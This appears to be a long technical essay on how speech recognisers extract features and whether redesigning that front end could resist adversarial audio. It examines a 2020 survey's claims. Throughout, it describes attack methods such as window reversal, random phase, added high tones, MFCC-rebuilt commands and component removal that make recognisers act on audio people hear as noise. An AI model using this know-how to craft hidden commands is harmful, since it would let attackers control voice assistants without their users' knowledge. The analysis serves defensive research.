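# Redesigning speech feature extraction to resist adversarial audio: why it is hard and what it costs in accuracy

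## How speech recognisers extract features, and the claim that redesign is hard

Automatic speech recognition converts spoken language into text. Phone assistants, dictation software and call transcription services depend on it. A recogniser works in two stages. The front end cleans the microphone signal and computes a small set of numbers, called features, from each short stretch of sound. The recognition model, today nearly always a neural network, then turns the sequence of features into words.

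Engineers modelled the front end only roughly on human hearing, and attackers can use the difference. Adversarial audio is sound made so that a recogniser and a human listener interpret it differently. A voice assistant may detect a command in a burst of noise that people ignore, or a recogniser may wrongly transcribe a sentence that people follow easily. One natural remedy is to redesign the front end to give attackers less to exploit. Abdullah, Warren and colleagues (2020) considered this remedy in their survey *SoK* ("systematization of knowledge") and judged it difficult and uncertain.

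The first machine that recognised speech had a mismatch of this kind. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, describe Radio Rex, a celluloid toy dog from the 1920s that jumped when sound energy at 500 Hz released a spring. The vowel in "Rex" has a strong resonance near that frequency. The toy in effect used a single feature, so any sound with enough energy at 500 Hz would have set it off, even if a person would not have heard it as "Rex".

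### From the microphone to the features

A digital recording is a list of air-pressure measurements, called samples. Speech systems usually use 16,000 samples a second, which can capture frequencies up to half that rate, or 8,000 Hz. People hear from about 20 Hz to 20,000 Hz, but most of the information in speech lies below 8,000 Hz.

A speech recogniser preprocesses audio before extracting features. A voice activity detector picks out the segments that contain speech, often by comparing their energy with a threshold, and drops the rest. A low-pass filter then removes high frequencies, which are mostly noise for a recogniser. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Modularized Approach to Study the Security of Automatic Speech Recognition Systems*, list further steps that systems may include: filters against background noise, a boost to the higher frequencies (where vowels carry less energy)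 and a change of sampling rate. *How Far Can the Gemma 4 Speech Encoder Go* (2026), an experiment with Google's speech encoder on Saudi and Gulf Arabic, upsamples telephone audio to 16,000 samples a second before feature extraction. Traditional telephone lines carry only 8,000 samples a second, and changing the rate cannot restore frequencies missing from the recording, so the range between 4,000 and 8,000 Hz stays practically empty for such calls.

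Speech changes too quickly for one measurement to describe a whole word, so the front end cuts the signal into short overlapping frames. Abdullah and colleagues give 20 milliseconds as the usual length, but most current systems use 25-millisecond frames and start a new one every 10 milliseconds. At 16,000 samples a second, a 25-millisecond frame holds 400 samples and shares 240 of them with the next frame.

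The discrete Fourier transform (DFT) then rewrites each frame as a sum of pure tones. For a frame of N samples s₀, s₁, … it computes, for each tone number k,

F_k = Σ s_n · [cos(2πkn/N) − i·sin(2πkn/N)], summed over n = 0, …, N − 1.

Each F_k is a complex number. Its magnitude |F_k| gives the strength of the tone, and its angle gives the phase, which is where in its cycle the tone starts. With 400 samples, the tones are 40 Hz apart, and 201 of them cover the range from 0 to 8,000 Hz. The transform itself loses no information, because an inverse formula returns the original 400 samples exactly.

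The next step is the first to lose information. The front end keeps the squared magnitude |F_k|² and discards the phase because, as Chen and colleagues note, human perception is less sensitive to it.

It then groups the tones into bands on the mel scale. This scale comes from listening experiments: equal steps in mel are steps in pitch that listeners judge equal, with 1,000 Hz fixed at 1,000 mel. A common formula for converting a frequency f in hertz is

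m = 2595 · log₁₀(1 + f/700).

By this formula, 8,000 Hz is about 2,840 mel and 4,000 Hz is about 2,146 mel. The upper half of the frequency range therefore covers 694 mel and gets about a quarter of the bands, while the lowest eighth, up to 1,000 Hz, gets more than a third. If a front end spreads 80 bands evenly over the mel scale, neighbouring band centres are about 50 Hz apart around 1,000 Hz and about 260 Hz apart near the top. Each band's value is a weighted sum of the squared magnitudes around its centre, with triangular weights that fall off on both sides. Two tones 100 Hz apart therefore fall in different bands at 1,000 Hz but largely in the same band at 7,500 Hz.

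The 2020 survey's mel formula mistakenly uses the spectral magnitude |F_k| in place of the frequency f. As written, the formula would compress loudness and leave the spacing of the frequencies unchanged. The survey's DFT formula is also non-standard, because it contains the argument of the cosine transform. Neither mistake affects the survey's reasoning.

The recogniser then takes the logarithm of the energy in each mel band. Perceived loudness grows much more slowly than physical intensity. According to Abdullah and colleagues, intensity must rise eightfold for the brain to perceive a doubling. The logarithm imitates this compression, so multiplying the energy in a band by eight adds the same amount to the feature whether the band was quiet or loud. The resulting log energies for every frame form the log-mel spectrogram.

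Older systems add one more step, the discrete cosine transform. From the B log energies L₀, L₁, … of a frame it computes

c_q = Σ L_b · cos(πq(2b + 1)/(2B)), summed over b = 0, …, B − 1,

and keeps only the first few values, commonly 13. These are the mel-frequency cepstral coefficients, or MFCCs. The low-numbered ones describe the broad shape of the spectrum, which depends on the position of the tongue and lips, and the front end discards the ones that describe fine detail.

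A frame of 400 samples is thus reduced to, for example, 80 log-mel values or 13 MFCCs. Over a whole recording the reduction is smaller, because the frames overlap. *Au-M-ol* (2026), a medical speech model that uses the encoder of OpenAI's recogniser Whisper, represents a 30-second input of 480,000 samples as 80 bands times 3,000 frames, or 240,000 numbers. Thirteen MFCCs per frame would leave 39,000. The kind of detail discarded matters more for security than the number of values kept, because sounds that differ only in discarded detail end up with nearly the same features.

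In 2020 Abdullah and colleagues called MFCCs the most common choice, but *Unified Learnable 2D Convolutional Feature Extraction for ASR* (2025) describes log-mel features as "arguably the most commonly used". Chen and colleagues attribute the change to the move from older statistical models to neural networks. The energies of neighbouring bands tend to rise and fall together, and the older models handled such correlated inputs badly. The cosine transform, the last step in computing MFCCs, removes most of that correlation. Neural networks handle correlated inputs well, so developers dropped the step. The front end has therefore changed before, although this change removed only the last stage and kept the earlier ones.

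### Word error rate, and the front ends of current recognisers

The standard measure of accuracy is the word error rate (WER), which is the number of words that a recogniser substituted, deleted or inserted, divided by the number of words in a correct reference text. If the speaker says "please turn off the kitchen light" and the recogniser returns "please turn of kitchen light now", it has substituted "of" for "off", deleted "the" and inserted "now". Three errors on six reference words give a WER of 50%. Because insertions count, the rate can exceed 100%. Redesigning the front end may reduce clean accuracy, which is accuracy on ordinary speech that nobody has tampered with.

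WER weighs all words alike. If the recogniser had returned "on" for "off" and got everything else right, the WER would have been 17%, but the command would have meant the opposite. In *Voice Code Bench joins the Open ASR Leaderboard*, Zhong and Bezzam (2026) compare results on 300 recordings of workplace speech full of file paths, phone numbers and similar values. Whisper large-v3 and NVIDIA's Parakeet TDT 0.6B v3 both had a WER near 10%, but Whisper preserved 87.3% of the exact values and Parakeet 78.8%. A small change in WER after a redesign is therefore weak evidence that the recogniser still works as well for commands.

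Two of the most accurate recognisers in a public ranking take mel-band features as input. Srivastav, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Open ASR Leaderboard*, compared 86 recognisers on the same English test sets, with results updated to March 2026. Cohere Transcribe ranked first, with an average WER of 5.42%, about one word in eighteen. Cohere (2026) describes the model's input as a log-mel spectrogram of audio at 16,000 samples a second. Alibaba's Qwen3-ASR, at 5.76%, takes 128 mel-band values per frame, according to the *Qwen3-ASR Technical Report* (2026). *Pruned CTC for Memory-Efficient Large-Vocabulary ASR Training* (2026), which fine-tunes the same models, gives the familiar 25 ms window and 10 ms step.

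The pattern holds across companies and model designs. *LFM2 Technical Report* (2025) describes a small language model whose audio input also uses 128 log-mel values, with a 25 ms window and a 10 ms step. *VISAI OpenSpeech* (November 2026) uses 80 values with the same timing. The French company Mistral built *Voxtral* (2025) on the Whisper encoder and so inherited its 128-band input. Mistral's *Voxtral Transcribe 3*, released in December 2026 with leading results in more than 50 languages, follows the same architecture. *Voxtral Realtime* (2026), a recogniser for live speech, is stronger evidence because Mistral designed its encoder anew and trained it from scratch, with no older input format to match, and still used a 128-band log-mel spectrogram.

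This shows what developers choose, which may differ from what accuracy requires. Lecture slides from the University of Toronto (2026) call the log-mel spectrogram "convenient, fast, and widely used", and convenience and habit are reasons to use it apart from accuracy. About a third of the open models on the leaderboard derive from Whisper, whose encoder accepts only log-mel spectrograms. Developers of closed systems often don't publish their designs, including Zoom, whose recogniser ranked just behind Cohere's. On a different index, run by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, a recogniser from the Chinese startup StepFun took first place in September 2026 with a WER of 1.7%. 24/7 Wall St.'s *StepFun's StepAudio 3 ASR takes the top non-streaming speech-to-text spot* (2026) reports the result but does not describe the front end.

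Some recognisers use a trained network, called a learned encoder, to compute features directly from the audio samples. The best model in the leaderboard's "self-supervised" group, which contains encoders of this type, ranked only 53rd in English, with a WER of 8.14%. That figure is an unfair measure of learned features because the model, from Meta, covers more than 1,600 languages, and Srivastav and colleagues found that wider language coverage reduced English accuracy among NVIDIA's recognisers. On their test of five other European languages, the Meta model had a WER of 4.39%, lower than Whisper large-v3's 4.81%.

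### The vocabulary of attacks

An untargeted attack succeeds if the recogniser returns anything other than the correct text, while a targeted attack must produce a particular text chosen by the attacker. In the survey's example, the speaker says "lock" and a targeted attacker wants the recogniser to return "open". Targeted attacks can be much harder, and the difficulty depends on the pair of words, since "lock" is closer to "clock" than to "open".

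Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. With white-box access, the attacker knows every component of the recogniser, including the neural network's weights, as anyone who downloads an open model does. With black-box access, the attacker can only submit audio and read the output, and knows at most what task the system performs. Grey-box access falls between the two, with some parts of the system public. Abdullah and colleagues add a "no-box" case, in which the attacker cannot submit test inputs. An example is a caller who wants to evade automated transcription of phone calls.

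An adaptive attacker knows which defence is in place and its settings, and adjusts the attack to it. The survey describes resistance to an attacker who is unaware of the defence as only the "minimal criteria" for a viable one. Of the five defences in the survey's overview, only one had been shown to work against an adaptive attacker, and it distinguished live voices from loudspeakers without changing the features.

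To describe how conspicuous an attack is, researchers often quote the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR), which compares the power of the original sound with the power of whatever the attacker added:

SNR = 10 · log₁₀(P_signal / P_noise) decibels.

At a signal-to-noise ratio of 20 decibels, the added sound has a hundredth of the power of the original, and at 40 decibels a ten-thousandth. The ratio is easy to compute, but Chen and colleagues point out that it measures how much the attacker changed the signal and does not directly measure what a person hears, so it is easy to overrate. Abdullah and colleagues make the same criticism of the mathematical distance between two recordings, which can be small even when the audio sounds jarring. Listening tests are better evidence, though their results vary with the listeners' age, native language and headphones.

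The distinction on which the redesign question turns is between two methods of attack. An optimisation attack treats the whole recogniser as a mathematical function f and searches for a small change δ to the audio x that brings the output close to a target y. In symbols, it minimises

ℓ(f(x + δ), y) + c · ‖δ‖,

where ℓ measures the distance from the target text and the second term penalises large changes. The search follows the gradient, which gives the direction in which a tiny change of the input improves the result most. An attacker with white-box access computes the gradient directly, and one without it has to estimate it from many queries.

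A signal-processing attack exploits a known difference between the front end and human hearing, and it affects the recogniser indirectly, through the features. It uses no gradients. In the survey's comparison of published attacks, the signal-processing attacks needed roughly 10 to 15 queries and a few seconds per sample, and one of them worked on 12 different systems. Optimisation attacks that estimate the gradient took hundreds of thousands of queries, and some white-box attacks took hours of computing. However, as of 2020 nobody had used a signal-processing attack to hide a chosen command in audio that sounds clean.

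Signal-processing attacks transfer from one recogniser to another because they depend on the front end, and many recognisers share much the same front end. Researchers disagreed about whether optimisation attacks also transfer. Abdullah and colleagues found that they almost never do, even between two copies of one recogniser with the same design, training data and random seed. They concluded that defenders should concentrate on attacks proven in black-box settings, including signal-processing attacks. Chen and colleagues, working at the same time, transferred adversarial audio from the open recogniser DeepSpeech to commercial systems, including Microsoft's. They attributed earlier failures to target phrases embedded too weakly in the audio. Their result counts for more than the failed attempts, because one working method is enough to show that transfer is possible. The disagreement matters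 for redesign because a front end that stopped every signal-processing attack would bring less safety if optimisation attacks also reach systems whose inner workings are secret.

### The claim about redesign and its four premises

Abdullah and colleagues doubt that adversarial training, the most popular defence in image recognition, can work against signal-processing attacks on speech. Adversarial training adds adversarial examples to the training data. Image classifiers nearly always take raw pixels, whereas speech recognisers depend on features that human experts specified by hand. If the front end filters out what separates an attack from ordinary speech, the model receives similar features for both, and training on those features cannot teach it to tell them apart. A defence would then have to change the front end.

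The survey then turns to that repair in a single paragraph on future directions. The techniques of feature extraction, it argues, with the DFT as its example, took decades to develop; researchers understand them well; they have greatly improved the accuracy of recognition. To find new ones that close the security gaps and keep the accuracy is "difficult and does not guarantee robustness". The paragraph cites no experiment with an alternative front end, so the case rests on reasoning from history. It contains four premises:

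1. The present front end has weaknesses that attackers can exploit.
2. The same techniques sustain the accuracy of recognition.
3. Replacing them tends to lower that accuracy.
4. A replacement would not guarantee robustness.

The best supported of these claims is that exploitable weaknesses exist, since the attacks work. But the attacks exploit two different faults. In some, the front end discards detail that listeners notice, so speech too mangled for people to understand still yields the features of a command. In others, the recogniser depends on parts of the sound that listeners barely use, so removing those parts changes the transcription while people hear the same sentence. The survey's argument against adversarial training applies only to the first fault. With the second, the features must have changed for the transcription to change, and a model could in principle learn from the difference.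 The two faults also need opposite fixes, since features would have to keep more of the sound to correct the first and less to correct the second.

The DFT is a slightly unfortunate example, because it is reversible and so loses no information. Information is lost when the recogniser drops the phase, sums the frequencies into bands and, with MFCCs, truncates the cosine transform. A designer could change any of these steps and keep the DFT. "Redesign" therefore covers anything from changing the number of bands to representing sound in a new way, and the decades of work behind the DFT are an argument against only the more radical changes.

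Replacing these techniques would not necessarily reduce accuracy. Mel bands and cosine transforms worked well with statistical models that needed compact, uncorrelated inputs, but a large neural network trained on a great deal of data may need less preprocessing, as the disappearance of the cosine transform suggests. Only measurements of clean accuracy with altered front ends can show how large any loss would be. Even a small loss matters commercially. Writing about adversarial training, Abdullah and colleagues observe that lower accuracy worsens users' experience and so reduces the vendor's profits.

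The premise about guarantees is the hardest to deny, partly because a guarantee is such a high standard. Hardly any defence in machine learning guarantees robustness, and the survey's own criteria for a strong defence are more modest. They include significantly increasing either the number of queries an attack needs or the audible distortion it adds. A new front end that raised the number of queries from 15 to 100,000, or forced attackers to make obvious changes to the sound instead of inaudible ones, would do well by those criteria without guaranteeing robustness.

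## Different sounds that produce nearly the same features

The best-documented weakness of present front ends is that they compute the same features, or nearly the same, from sounds that differ. A frame of only four samples shows how this happens. Take the samples (1, 2, 0, 0) and play them backwards, which gives (0, 0, 2, 1). The DFT turns the two frames into

(1, 2, 0, 0) → 3, 1 − 2i, −1, 1 + 2i

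(0, 0, 2, 1) → 3, −2 + i, 1, −2 − i.

These complex numbers differ, but both rows have the magnitudes 3, √5, 1, √5. The front end drops the phase and keeps only the squared magnitudes, so its output is the same whether the samples run forward or backward. Such a function is many-to-one, and two inputs with the same output form a collision.

A real frame of 400 samples allows far more collisions. Its 201 magnitudes fix the strength of every tone, but 199 of those tones can start at any point in their cycle. Each combination of starting points is a different waveform with the same magnitudes. Later steps add more collisions. The mel bands merge neighbouring tones, so energy can move within a band without changing the features. The low-pass filter removes high frequencies, however loud they were.

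Most collisions are harmless. If people hear the same words in both sounds, the recogniser should treat them alike. A collision helps an attacker only when people hear the two sounds differently, such as one as a command and the other as noise.

### Why retraining fails on identical features

A recogniser computes g(φ(x)) for a sound x, where φ is the front end and g is the recognition model. If φ(x) = φ(x′), then g(φ(x)) = g(φ(x′)) for every g. *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* (Feather, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) states the same rule for any network that processes its input in successive stages: when two inputs have the same representation at one stage, no later stage can recover the difference. Adversarial training changes only g, so it cannot separate the two sounds.

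Suppose a defender collects distorted recordings of "open the door" whose features are identical to those of ordinary recordings, and trains the model to reject the distorted ones. If a quarter of the training examples with those features are labeled "reject", the model can do no better than assign all of them a 25% probability of being an attack. Wherever the defender sets the threshold, the system will either accept the attacks or reject the genuine commands along with them.

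In the 2020 survey, Abdullah and colleagues concluded that adversarial training might lower accuracy here without adding any robustness, whereas it usually lowers accuracy on ordinary inputs but makes the model harder to attack. They wrote only that training "might not work", and that attacks and ordinary speech have "similar" features. The equation above does not apply when features are merely similar. A model can in principle learn to separate φ(x) from φ(x′) whenever they differ, provided the difference is regular enough to learn. The argument therefore depends on whether real attacks produce exact collisions or only near ones.

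### Distorted commands against twelve systems

Two early attacks, Cocaine Noodles (2015) and Hidden Voice Commands (2016), exploited the information that features leave out. Both reduced a spoken command to its MFCCs and rebuilt a sound from those few numbers. The rebuilt sound matches the command's features but lacks much of the detail that people rely on. *A Practical Survey on Emerging Threats from AI-driven Voice Attacks* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2023) lists Google's assistant of the time as the target of both. The attacks worked from distances of about 30 and 50 centimetres. Hidden Voice Commands took considerable human effort to collect feedback from the target, according to *Black-box Adversarial Attacks on Commercial Speech Platforms with Minimal Information* (2021). KENKU (2023) also matches MFCCs, but uses an automated search on the attacker's own computer.

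The survey's case rests mostly on a broader attack by its lead author. In *Practical Hidden Voice Attacks against Speech and Speaker Recognition Systems*, Abdullah, Garcia and colleagues (2019) distorted recordings of commands in four ways and looked for versions that sounded like noise but that recognisers still transcribed correctly. Window reversal plays very short stretches of the recording backwards, as in the four-sample example. Random phase keeps the strength of each tone but scrambles the point in its cycle where the tone starts. The third distortion adds loud tones above the range of speech, which people hear but the recogniser's low-pass filter removes. The fourth speeds up the recording, because recognisers have to handle fast speech.

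Unlike the other methods, speeding up a command produces clearly different features. A command played at one and a half times its normal speed fills a third fewer frames. When the attack works, it is because the recognition model is robust to this change.

The researchers tested 12 systems, ten that transcribe speech and two that identify speakers. Seven were commercial services from companies such as Google, Microsoft and IBM. The team treated all 12 as black boxes and obtained about 20,000 distorted samples that the recognisers transcribed correctly. For the commercial services, they found a working sample in fewer than ten queries. They report a 100% success rate for every phrase, meaning that at least one sample worked for each phrase, not that every sample did. One open recogniser could not understand the command phrases even without distortion, so the team gave it an easier test, using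 phrases from the speech collection it was trained on.

The attack also worked when the audio was played through a loudspeaker to a microphone one foot away. Of seven recognisers tested this way, those from Google and Microsoft's Bing transcribed all four commands, IBM's and Houndify's transcribed three, and Wit.ai's transcribed two. Mozilla's DeepSpeech transcribed all 15 of its samples. A version of the open-source recogniser Kaldi failed on all the samples first chosen for it, and transcribed four out of four only after the researchers switched to milder distortions. The over-the-air tests used window reversal, combined with speeding up for Kaldi, so these results do not apply to random phase or added tones.

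A voice activity detector discards stretches of noise before feature extraction. The researchers ran a standard detector on 36 randomly chosen attack files, and it correctly located the speech in all of them. The distortions do not alter the pauses between words, and the words keep enough of the energy pattern of speech for the detector to recognize them. When they ran it on two files from Hidden Voice Commands, an older attack, it labelled almost everything as speech, including the noise between words, which could confuse the transcription. Two files are too few to show much about the older attack, but 36 out of 36 is fairly good evidence that voice activity detection does not stop the newer one.

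### The argument that a changed front end would be less accurate

Abdullah and colleagues considered altering the front end in 2019 but dismissed the idea in a few sentences, writing that changing or removing its steps would reduce the recogniser's accuracy. This may well be true of some changes, but they give no measurements and cite no other work to support it. The survey published the following year adds only the history of the techniques.

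Their other argument looks stronger, but it shows at most that the attack does not need the later steps of feature extraction, such as the cosine transform. They note that the attack worked on DeepSpeech, which they say "does not use any predefined signal processing". But an earlier section of the same paper describes DeepSpeech as a network that translates "raw audio spectrograms" into words, and computing a spectrogram already involves the framing, the Fourier transform and the loss of phase that window reversal and random phase exploit. The result does not show whether a network that takes the samples directly as input would have the same weakness. If it did, redesigning the front end would be largely pointless.

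### How much of the attack relies on exact collisions

Abdullah and colleagues call the features of an attack and of ordinary speech "virtually identical", but they did not measure the distance between them. The description is doubtful for window reversal. The four-sample frames collided because the reversed stretch was exactly as long as the frame. In the over-the-air tests, the shortest reversed windows that worked lasted 1 to about 3.4 milliseconds, depending on the recogniser, so a 25-millisecond frame would contain roughly 7 to 25 of them.

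Reversing pieces of a frame generally changes its spectrum. For example, the eight-sample frame (0, 1, 2, 1, 0, −1, −2, −1) holds one slow wave. Its slowest tone has magnitude 6.83, and the tone three times as fast has magnitude 1.17. Reversing each pair of samples gives (1, 0, 1, 2, −1, 0, −1, −2), in which both tones have magnitude 4.90. The faster tone's share of the energy rises from 3% to 50% because the reversal makes the wave jagged, and any front end with a Fourier transform would register this added high-frequency energy.

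Experiments with real speech support this. In *Data Augmentation with Locally-time Reversed Speech for Automatic Speech Recognition*, Ng and Lee (2021) trained recognisers with 80 mel-band features on ordinary English and Mandarin speech, then tested them on speech reversed within windows of 5 to 50 milliseconds. The error rate rose at 5 milliseconds, fell again for windows of about 15 to 30 milliseconds, and climbed steadily towards 50, which indicates that reversal does change the features. Ng and Lee attribute the peak at 5 milliseconds partly to noise from the breaks between windows.

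Two of the 2019 results also suggest that the features are not identical. No recogniser correctly transcribed a sample with windows shorter than 1 millisecond, but if the features had matched exactly, the degree of distortion would not have mattered. When Kaldi failed on the first over-the-air samples, the researchers suggested that its training data contained too little noisy speech, which could only matter if the features differed.

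Overlap between frames is another reason to expect near-collisions. Phase retrieval means reconstructing a signal from only the magnitudes of its Fourier transform. A single frame usually has no unique reconstruction, as the four-sample example shows. According to the overview *Phase Retrieval* (2015), the same is true of a series of frames that do not overlap, because nothing links the phase of one frame to that of the next.

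Overlap ties neighbouring frames together. The signals (1, 2, 3, 1) and (1, 2, −3, −1) have the same magnitudes when cut into separate frames of two samples, because changing the sign of a whole frame changes only its phase. But a frame that straddles the middle contains (2, 3) in the first signal and (2, −3) in the second. Its magnitudes are 5 and 1 for the first signal, and 1 and 5 for the second, so the two can be told apart. *STFT Phase Retrieval* (2015) proves the general result that if neighbouring frames overlap, the magnitudes determine almost every signal that has no zero samples, up to one overall phase. For audio, the only remaining ambiguity is the sign of the whole signal, which people cannot hear.

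Dropping the phase destroys much less information than it seems to. This is plausible because, with a new frame every 10 milliseconds, the front end computes 201 magnitudes for every 160 new samples, which is more than enough to determine the samples. The larger loss comes when mel bands reduce the 201 magnitudes to 80 values. With only 80 values for 160 samples, some different sounds must produce exactly the same features, and 13 MFCCs allow far more of these collisions. This may be why the early attacks rebuilt commands from MFCCs. To remove exact collisions, a designer would gain more from using finer frequency bands than from restoring the phase.

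The collision argument against adversarial training therefore applies to fewer cases than the survey suggests. It holds strictly for the added high tones, because filtering leaves the same features as the clean command. But if the microphone records frequencies above the cut-off, there is a simple remedy: the device can measure the energy there before filtering and reject input with an implausible amount. This wouldn't change the features, so the only drawback would be false alarms from other high-pitched sounds.

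Window reversal changes the features and the model tolerates the change, so training could in principle make it less tolerant. Ng and Lee did train on reversed speech, but they labelled it with the correct words to give the recogniser more varied material. Accuracy on ordinary speech generally improved. On one English test set, adding copies with reversed windows of 5 and 10 milliseconds cut the WER from 14.5% to 9.9%, although varying the speed of the recordings worked about as well. When the recogniser also used a separate language model, the copies brought no gain on that test set, where the WER was 4.5% without them and 4.6% with them. The experiment shows that training on such audio need not harm clean accuracy. But a recogniser trained this way has learned to accept reversed speech, and a defender wants it to reject that speech. Testing the survey's prediction would require training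 with the label "reject".

### Whether people would have failed to understand the commands

A distorted command works as an attack only if listeners don't recognize it. Abdullah and colleagues argued from psychoacoustics, the study of how people perceive sound, that listeners hear discontinuous signals as noise and find rapid speech hard to follow. They did not test this, rejecting a small listening study as "redundant and prone to error" because listeners and their equipment differ too much. Instead, they put their samples online and invited readers to compare them with those of Hidden Voice Commands, which had paid people over the internet to transcribe its audio.

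Despite those differences, even an imperfect listening test would have been better evidence than general principles, especially since researchers had already found people surprisingly good at understanding reversed speech. *Intelligibility of locally time-reversed speech*, which compares several languages, reports that listeners identify sentences correctly when every 20- or 40-millisecond segment is reversed.

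The evidence on shorter windows is more favourable to the attack. Gotoh, Tohyama and Houtgast (2017), in *The effect of permutations of time samples in the speech waveform*, tested reversed frames lasting from an eighth of a millisecond to two seconds. People understood essentially nothing at around 1 millisecond, essentially everything at 4 to 32 milliseconds, and nothing again above about 100 milliseconds. The study blended overlapping frames, so its figures may not apply exactly to the attack. If they roughly do, the samples with 1-millisecond windows, which worked on Kaldi and Houndify, were probably unintelligible. Bing needed windows of at least 3.4 milliseconds, close to the length at which people understand everything. The window lengths that keep speech recognisable to a machine but unintelligible to people therefore span only a few milliseconds.

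Outside that gap, people and recognisers behave much alike. Adolfi, Bowers and Poeppel (2022), in *Successes and critical failures of neural networks in capturing human-like speech recognition*, gave reversed, shuffled and speeded-up speech to neural recognisers of several designs and compared the errors with published results for people. On reversed speech, the recognisers' performance curve closely matched the human one. Compressing or stretching the speech also degraded their performance much as it does people's, and they did worst when the speech ran four times too fast or too slow. Speeding up a command is therefore a weak way to hide it, because it impairs the recogniser about as much as the listener.

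Wang and colleagues repeated the attacks on commercial systems in 2023, using ten samples for each combination of attack and system. They also computed an intelligibility score, which compares the distorted recording with the original and is higher for clearer speech.

| Distortion | Intelligibility score | Accepted by three cloud services | Accepted by five voice assistants, over the air |
|---|---|---|---|
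| Sound rebuilt from MFCCs | 0.57 | 28 of 30 | 4 of 50 |
| Window reversal | 0.42 | 27 of 30 | 7 of 50 |
| Random phase | 0.06 | 0 of 30 | 0 of 50 |

The recognisers accepted only the audio that was still fairly intelligible. Window reversal's apparent success against cloud services is doubtful because a person would also understand the audio. Wang and colleagues used 5-millisecond windows, which are longer than those used in 2019 and within the range in which Gotoh and colleagues' listeners understood nearly everything. The failure of random phase is also hard to interpret. Scrambling phase over a long stretch of sound spreads energy into neighbouring frames, which changes the features, and the description of the test doesn't give the segment length.

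Apple's Siri and Samsung's Bixby accepted none of the adversarial audio played over the air. Wang and colleagues suggest that this is because the sound loses quality on the way to the microphone and voice assistants are designed to ignore noisy input so that they don't wake by accident. Siri and Bixby were also the least responsive to genuine users in noisy rooms.

These figures may not hold for the recognisers of 2025 and 2026. Models such as Cohere Transcribe and Qwen3-ASR still take mel-band features, so any exact collisions those features allow remain possible. But near-collisions depend on how much distortion the model tolerates, which can change with each new model and training set.

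### What keeping the phase or shortening the frames would change

If the front end kept the phase, collisions within a single frame would disappear. The model would receive 1 − 2i for one of the four-sample frames and −2 + i for the other, and could learn to tell them apart. But it would also receive a lot of irrelevant variation. If a speaker starts one sample (1/16,000 of a second) later, the phase of a 4,000 Hz tone shifts by a quarter of a cycle while its magnitude hardly changes, and no listener notices the delay. The model would have to learn to ignore these shifts, and wherever it did so poorly, an attacker could alter the transcription through phase changes that people barely hear.

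The benefit would probably be modest, because people make little use of phase over such short times. In *Robustness of speech intelligibility at moderate levels of spectral degradation*, Broussard, Hickok and Saberi (2017) scrambled the phase of sentences within segments of various lengths and asked 15 listeners to type what they heard. With segments of 30 milliseconds, about the length of a recogniser's frame, scrambling seemed to make no difference if the strengths of the tones were intact. With segments of 250 milliseconds or more, the strongest scrambling made the speech unintelligible. Phase did help at 30 milliseconds when the strengths were also partly corrupted, so it might be worth keeping for noisy recordings. As a defence, keeping phase would mostly restore a detail that attackers can hardly use on its own, since people can still understand a command when its phase is scrambled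 within a frame.

Shorter frames would record more precisely when energy arrives, so reversing windows of 2 or 3 milliseconds should disturb the features more. But shorter frames also capture less frequency detail. A 5-millisecond frame holds 80 samples, and its tones are 200 Hz apart instead of 40, which is too coarse to separate the harmonics of most voices. Only 41 tones cover the range up to 8,000 Hz, fewer than the 80 mel bands of many current systems. The front end would also have to produce several times as many frames to cover the same recording.

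Making the frames too short would help the attacker. With frames of about 1 millisecond, reversing the audio in 1-millisecond windows would leave the features almost unchanged but make the speech unintelligible to people. The usual 25-millisecond frames match human hearing fairly well in this respect, because reversing 25-millisecond windows leaves the features unchanged but people can still understand the speech.

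Neither change would affect collisions that arise inside the recognition model. Feather and colleagues studied these in two neural networks trained to recognise words from a representation of sound modelled on the inner ear. With full access to each network, they adjusted noise until it produced nearly the same activity at a chosen stage as a recording of real speech. Twenty listeners then tried to identify the word from 793 possibilities. They recognised fewer words when the sounds had been matched at later stages, and many of the late-stage sounds were completely unrecognisable, though the networks still identified the word. Because these collisions come from what the network learned, even a front end that preserved every sample would not remove them.

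## Sound that recognisers use and listeners do not

Front ends also keep parts of the sound that people cannot hear, or can hear but do not need. The recognition model learns to rely on them, so an attacker can mislead it by altering sound that listeners barely notice.

The logarithm in the front end makes it easier to change a recogniser's features without a listener noticing. Suppose that during a vowel one mel band has an energy of 1,000,000 and a nearby band has 100. Adding 300 to the loud band raises its log energy by about a thousandth of a decibel, while adding 300 to the quiet band quadruples its energy and raises its log energy by 6 decibels. Removing all the energy from the quiet band takes away only 0.01% of the two bands' total, but the quiet band's log energy falls to whatever minimum the front end allows. If the loud band masks the quiet one, a listener will notice none of these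 changes.

### Hearing thresholds and masking

The threshold in quiet is the lowest level at which a person can hear a tone in silence. It varies with frequency, and other sounds raise it. In frequency masking, a loud tone makes quieter tones at nearby frequencies inaudible. *Adversarial Attacks Against Automatic Speech Recognition Systems via Psychoacoustic Hiding* (Schönherr, Kohls and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a 60-decibel tone at 1,000 Hz, which raises the threshold for the frequencies around it. In temporal masking, a loud sound makes quieter ones inaudible for a few milliseconds, according to Ruhr University Bochum's *How voice assistants follow inaudible commands* (2019). MP3 compression saves space by dropping detail below such thresholds.

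Software can estimate the masking threshold for any recording. In *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition*, Qin, Carlini and colleagues (2019) find audible peaks in the spectrum that are louder than everything close to them. They draw a threshold that slopes down on both sides of each peak, then combine these curves with the threshold in quiet. The result, θ(k), is the level below which people should not hear an added component at frequency k.

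The threshold changes from moment to moment because it depends on the sound. A component at 3,000 Hz may be inaudible during one vowel and obvious in the next pause, so no fixed filter can remove everything that people cannot hear. The estimate also assumes a playback volume. Both teams set the loudest component to about 95 decibels, and a listener who turns the volume higher may hear details that fall below the estimated threshold.

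### The Kenansville attack

In *Hear "No Evil", See "Kenansville"*, Abdullah, Rahman and colleagues (2019) set out to show that recognisers rely on components of speech that people can do without. They originally presented their untargeted attack as a way for dissidents to evade automated surveillance of phone calls. The title comes from a recogniser that transcribed "No Evil" as "Kenansville".

The method splits a recording into components, discards the weakest and rebuilds the sound from the rest. A search of at most 15 queries finds the smallest removal that causes a wrong transcription. The team used two methods to split the sound, the DFT and singular spectrum analysis (SSA). SSA derives its components from the recording itself instead of using a fixed set of tones, so the strongest components describe the recording's main patterns and the weakest are mostly noise.

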